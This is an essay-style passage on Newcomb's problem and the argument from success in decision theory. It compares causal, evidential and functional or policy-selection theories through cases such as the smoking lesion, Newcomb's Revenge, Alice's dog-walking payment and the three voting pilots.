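The argument from success began as a taunt, when people who had taken one box and become rich asked those who had taken both, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Lewis used the question as the title of his 1981 paper. At the time, it came mostly from evidential decision theorists, who take one box because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. Gauthier later complained more generally that on the self-interest theory it can be a curse to be rational. In the blog post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagines a two-boxer replying that it isn't the two-boxer's fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions. He describes this as the dominant view among decision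 theorists and rejects it. He and Soares later made the argument from success central to their case for functional theory.

### Holding the situation fixed

*Riches and Rationality* presents the causal theorist's answer as a conversation between two players. Erica, who took one box, asks Chloe, who defends taking both, why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because "you had more money in front of you!"

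Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box B was full | Box B was empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 people got $1,000,000 | 10 people got nothing | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 people got $1,001,000 | 990 people got $1,000 | $11,000 |

Among people who found a full box, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more than those who took one, and the same is true among people who found an empty box. One-boxers did better on average only because nearly all of them found a full box. Similarly, a surgeon who takes the hardest cases may lose more patients than her colleagues and still be the best choice for any particular patient. Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, which shares its title with Lewis's paper, describes this as the two-boxers' standard response. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers tend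 to do better but deny that better choices are the reason.

A policy theorist will say the surgeon is a poor comparison. The predictor filled each box or left it empty because of how its owner would choose, but the surgeon's way of operating is not why her patients were sicker. If we hold the boxes' contents fixed, we leave out the main benefit of being a one-boxer.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares also hold some things fixed when they compare agents. They discuss a lesion that makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. The average smoker then gets $109,000 and the average abstainer gets $892,000.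 Yudkowsky and Soares still think the agent should smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

Both sides therefore hold fixed whatever does not depend on the agent's choice. They disagree about whether the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem depend on that choice. Nobody can say which theory does better there, in the sense that matters, without first taking a side on this question.

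Yudkowsky and Soares argue for treating the lesion and the predictor differently. A causal agent offered the chance to bind herself in advance would eagerly commit to taking one box but refuse to commit to never smoking, so even she sees a relevant difference between the cases. But she can explain that difference in causal terms, since binding herself early enough would cause the predictor to fill the box but would never remove the lesion. She thinks the two cases are alike once the predictor has left.

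### Which theory has the best record

Causal theorists would have a simple answer if they could describe a matching problem in which one-boxers were predictably poor. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis explains why such a problem is hard to construct for an evidential theorist. Suppose the predictor convincingly announces that he rewards people in advance for a choice the evidential theorist considers irrational. Making that choice is now good evidence of having been rewarded, so it is rational by her standard, which contradicts the assumption that she considers it irrational.

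Later writers avoided the contradiction by giving the agent more information before she chooses. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, evidential and causal agents alike take everything they can see and usually get only $1,000. Meacham reports another case, from Arntzenius, in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

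If the evidential agent hears that she will win, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because $2 is more than $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to win once, lose nine times and finish $7 down. The causal agent ignores the announcements because they have no influence on the games. She bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up.

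Because of these cases, evidential theorists can't claim that people who follow their theory generally do better. The cases are not a problem for the policy theorist. She would also bet on the Yankees every time, since that is the best policy before the announcements begin, and she gets the million when the boxes are transparent. The argument from success therefore supports her theory better than it supports evidential theory, which it was first used to defend.

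Meacham also discusses a test that judges each theory by its own standard. A decision rule is self-recommending if an agent who used it to choose a rule for all her future decisions could choose that same rule. He restricts the test to agents who respond properly to evidence, whose aims do not change, and who are nearly certain to follow whatever rule they adopt. Evidential theory fails when Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and causal theory fails when Satan offers Eve the apple, because in each case an agent who used the theory to choose a rule would choose one that requires different behavior. This is more awkward for the causal theorist than a rival's claim to do better, since she reaches the result by her own calculation. But Parfit would say that it shows only which rule is useful, as he did about theories that imply people should believe something else.

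### Rewarding people for being irrational

Parfit challenges the second premise when he replies to Gauthier that rewarding crazy reasoning does not make it any better. If a billionaire paid people to expect tails after a run of heads, they could get rich, but they would still be wrong about coins. He thinks any good theory should allow that irrational reasoning and irrational action can both be in a person's interests.

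Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They agree that it would not be a good theory even if a predictor rewarded everyone who followed it and punished everyone else. In their view, Newcomb's predictor is different because she does not care how people reach their decisions, so someone who took one box for alphabetical reasons would also get the million.

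They add that causal theorists cannot dismiss a new theory's success just by saying that the problem rewards irrationality, since the dispute is about whether taking one box is irrational. Meacham makes a similar criticism. The causal theorist's reply shows that her position is consistent, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share it.

That is fair, but Parfit's point still has force when a predictor rewards only acts. The demon who rewards people in advance for burning their manuscripts need not care how they reach that decision, and Parfit would presumably still think it irrational to burn them once the money has arrived. A policy theorist who cites the money as proof that burning them is rational is assuming that a reward for an act can make the act rational, even though a reward for a way of reasoning cannot.

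### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz instead disputes the first premise, that policy-selection agents do better. He uses a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon fills the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. If neither predictor makes mistakes, the results are as follows.

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
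|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The one-boxer gains $999,000 in the first problem and loses $1,000,000 in the second. An agent who will face exactly one of these problems does better as a one-boxer only if the probability that she will face Newcomb's is more than 50.03%. Schwarz concludes that we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

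A policy theorist can accept this, because her theory does not require her to take one box whatever else she might face. Suppose she knows from the start that a fair coin will decide which of the two predictors she meets. Being a one-boxer is then worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $500,500, and being a two-boxer is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = $501,000. An updateless agent would therefore take both boxes even if the coin sent her to Newcomb's predictor. If she had originally thought Newcomb's predictor was more likely, she would take one box, and would do badly if she met the other predictor.

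So Newcomb's Revenge is a stronger objection to a fixed habit of taking one box than to choosing policies. But it also means that policy-selection theorists' verdict on Newcomb's problem depends on which other predictors the agent thought she might meet.

### What counts as a fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated cases like Schwarz's. They grant that a mind reader could give a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that no theory does best in every problem. They claim only that functional theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem would then be fair, and Newcomb's Revenge would be unfair because its demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem.

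Schwarz finds Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge completely analogous, since each demon rewards people for having a certain disposition. But in Newcomb's problem, unlike in Newcomb's Revenge, the contents of the box depend on how the agent would respond to the offer in front of her. One can recognize this difference without first accepting functional theory.

It is harder to say where one problem ends and another begins. If a coin toss determines which predictor the agent meets, we could treat the whole arrangement as a single fair problem, whose outcome depends only on what she does in it, and Newcomb's Revenge as one half of that problem. Policy theorists already treat counterfactual mugging this way, since what the agent receives if the coin lands one way depends on what she would have done if it had landed the other way.

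The phrase "depends only on how she behaves" causes more trouble because, as Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, each side will read it differently. If an outcome depends on behavior whenever the behavior is evidence for it, evidential agents will often do best. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because what the agent gets also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she can no longer control. On a reading that suits functional theory, the problem is fair and one-boxers do better. Schwarz complains that nobody has given an independent standard by which functional theory always does best.

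On that reading, the success of choosing policies is also unsurprising. If an agent's policy determines her payoff, and she knows the payoff of each policy, then a theory on which she should pick the policy with the highest payoff can hardly do worse than its rivals. Its good record in such problems therefore gives us little further reason to think it correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that even their informal idea is hard to make precise. Suppose someone owns a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The functional agent always loses, while a causal agent may win. This seems unfair to the functional agent, although the punishment depends only on what each player does. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare the functional agent's result with the result a causal agent gets when the copy is of the causal agent, but they do not know how to find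 the matching game in general.

Schwarz and one of his readers worked out a less contrived example. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks him to give back $9. She explains that she had worked out before paying him that under functional theory he should return the $9, and this amused her so much that she paid him $20. If the theory had implied that he should keep the money, she would have paid him only $10. A Fred who follows functional theory returns the $9, because $11 is better than $10. A Fred who follows causal theory keeps all $20, since Alice based the payment on what functional theory implies and not on which theory he follows.

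Alice does not care which theory Fred follows, yet the functional Fred ends up with $9 less than the causal Fred. The functional Fred's payment depended on what his own procedure would do, while the causal Fred's depended on a theory he does not use. A problem can therefore be fair to one player and unfair to another, which makes it hard to rank theories using such problems.

### Procreation

Schwarz gives another case, without a demon, in which functional agents seem to do worse. A man deciding whether to have children is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that he would not exist. He would much rather have a miserable life than none, so according to Schwarz the theory recommends that he have children.

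Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 80, and never existing 0. Let *d* be the probability that he would not have existed if his procedure's output were "have no children". Under functional theory, having no children is worth 100(1 − *d*), so he should have them if *d* is above 20%. Under causal theory, he should not have them whatever *d* is, since he already exists and nothing he does now can change that. When *d* is above 20%, the functional agent therefore ends up with 80 and the causal agent with 100.

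One reader objected that the man's father was in a different position. The man wants to secure his own existence, but having a son would not have secured the father's. If the father had decided against children for that reason, the two decisions would not be linked as the example requires. Schwarz answered that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and he could be wrong. The example is therefore still possible, but functional theorists can still ask why the man should believe that his father's procedure had the same input as his own.

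Another reader said the comparison is unfair because the two agents face different options. A causal agent can remain childless without risking his existence, while a functional agent cannot. This may be a good defence, but it is very close to Chloe's complaint that Erica had more money in front of her. Someone who uses it here needs to explain why causal theorists may not use it in Newcomb's problem.

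### Whether trustworthiness usually pays

The strange cases may matter little because they are rare. The reader who told Schwarz that life mostly rewards trustworthiness argued that people constantly judge others' characters to decide whether to give them power or be vulnerable to them. In the reader's view, people who really are trustworthy reliably do well from this, and demons who reward the opposite are rare. According to a reply in the same discussion, real people also care about one another, their own integrity, their reputations and punishing unfair offers. Once we count these aims, many everyday cases may no longer resemble Newcomb's problem.

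The reader gave no figures, and relevant ones would be hard to collect. Honesty protects people's reputations, so a causal agent would have a reason to be honest too, and showing that honest people prosper would not be enough. The evidence would have to come from people who could break their word without later consequences, and whose partners had judged beforehand whether they would. It would also have to include cases that resemble Newcomb's Revenge, such as a firm that hires a salesman because it expects him to mislead customers, and so rewards him for what he would do to someone else.

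Schwarz agrees that situations like blackmail and the Prisoner's Dilemma are common and have been throughout our evolution. But he thinks an agent can do well in them by having different aims. In one example, Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish causal agent confesses. Suppose instead that Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if Twinky also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve ten either way. Twinky therefore has a reason to stay silent while still following causal decision theory.

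One critic objected that this confuses goals with strategies, because we can compare how well two theories serve a person's aims only if we keep those aims fixed. The objection is right when we are comparing theories, but it does not help someone who cites the success of trustworthy people as evidence for policy-selection theory, since those people may instead follow causal theory and care about others.

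A case that grew out of the same discussion is harder for Schwarz. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote and must choose whether to continue or divert. They have the same data and know they will almost certainly reach the same conclusion. They should continue unless something has gone wrong with one of them. But each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which is evidence that something has gone wrong. So according to causal theory, it seems each pilot should vote to divert, and they divert even when nothing is wrong. Schwarz finds this perplexing and notes that such a problem would be fairly easy to set up.

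He suggests that the voting system is badly designed. It would work if each pilot voted as though the others were not there, with the plane diverting unless all three agreed. But he admits that this does not settle what a pilot should do in the badly designed system.

### Whether the two sides answer one question

Schwarz separates designing an agent from advising one. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole life should consider which offers it will receive because of its dispositions. Depending on the agent's surroundings, she might choose functional theory, or causal theory with generous or vengeful aims. She would avoid functional theory if someone would punish agents for using it. None of this shows what the agent should do once it faces a particular choice. In the blackmail case, an agent who has already received the letter does better by following causal theory, and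 so does one who can see a million dollars in one of Newcomb's transparent boxes.

Some people conclude that the two kinds of theory don't really conflict, because causal theorists rate acts while policy theorists rate commitments or designs for agents. This explains why both sides accept each other's arithmetic and agree about binding. It also makes the argument from success useful for deciding what kind of agent to build or what habits to teach a child, since we should then ask how well such agents fare, provided that we know what they will encounter.

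But the hitchhiker at the cash machine cannot follow both theories if she should keep her money under causal theory and hand it over under commitment theory. Saying that she is committed to paying helps only if the commitment leaves her no choice. If she can still walk away, she still has to decide whether to honour it.

Gauthier held that calling an act irrational means saying that it should not be done, so he thought Lewis could not approve of deterrence and condemn retaliation. Parfit replied that acts like retaliation may be unwelcome side effects of a useful disposition. In his view, they should happen in one sense, because we should arrange things so that they will, but they may still be irrational.

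Parfit's distinction works well for the drugged father, who needs to be in a state that makes him burn his manuscripts but gains nothing from burning them. It is less helpful to a clear-headed hitchhiker who asks what to do now, rather than whether it was good that she was disposed to pay. On the self-interest theory, she should keep the money. Parfit can therefore use his two senses of "should" to approve of her disposition, but he still disagrees with the policy theorist about her act.

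The policy theorist must then explain why the hitchhiker should act on a ranking of policies she made before she was safe. Meacham considers this challenge to his own cohesive theory, on which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act. Critics ask why an agent should do what seemed reasonable given her initial beliefs instead of what seems reasonable given her current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by her current beliefs, the critics have assumed the standard theory. If it means whatever cohesive theory prescribes, she is already doing what is reasonable now. Neither definition would persuade the other side, and Meacham says we are justified in accepting a theory like his only to the extent that its prescriptions seem intuitively correct. *Richness and rationality* likewise defends the view, which it attributes to Lewis and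 Terry Horgan among others, that the argument from success does not settle the dispute over causal theory.
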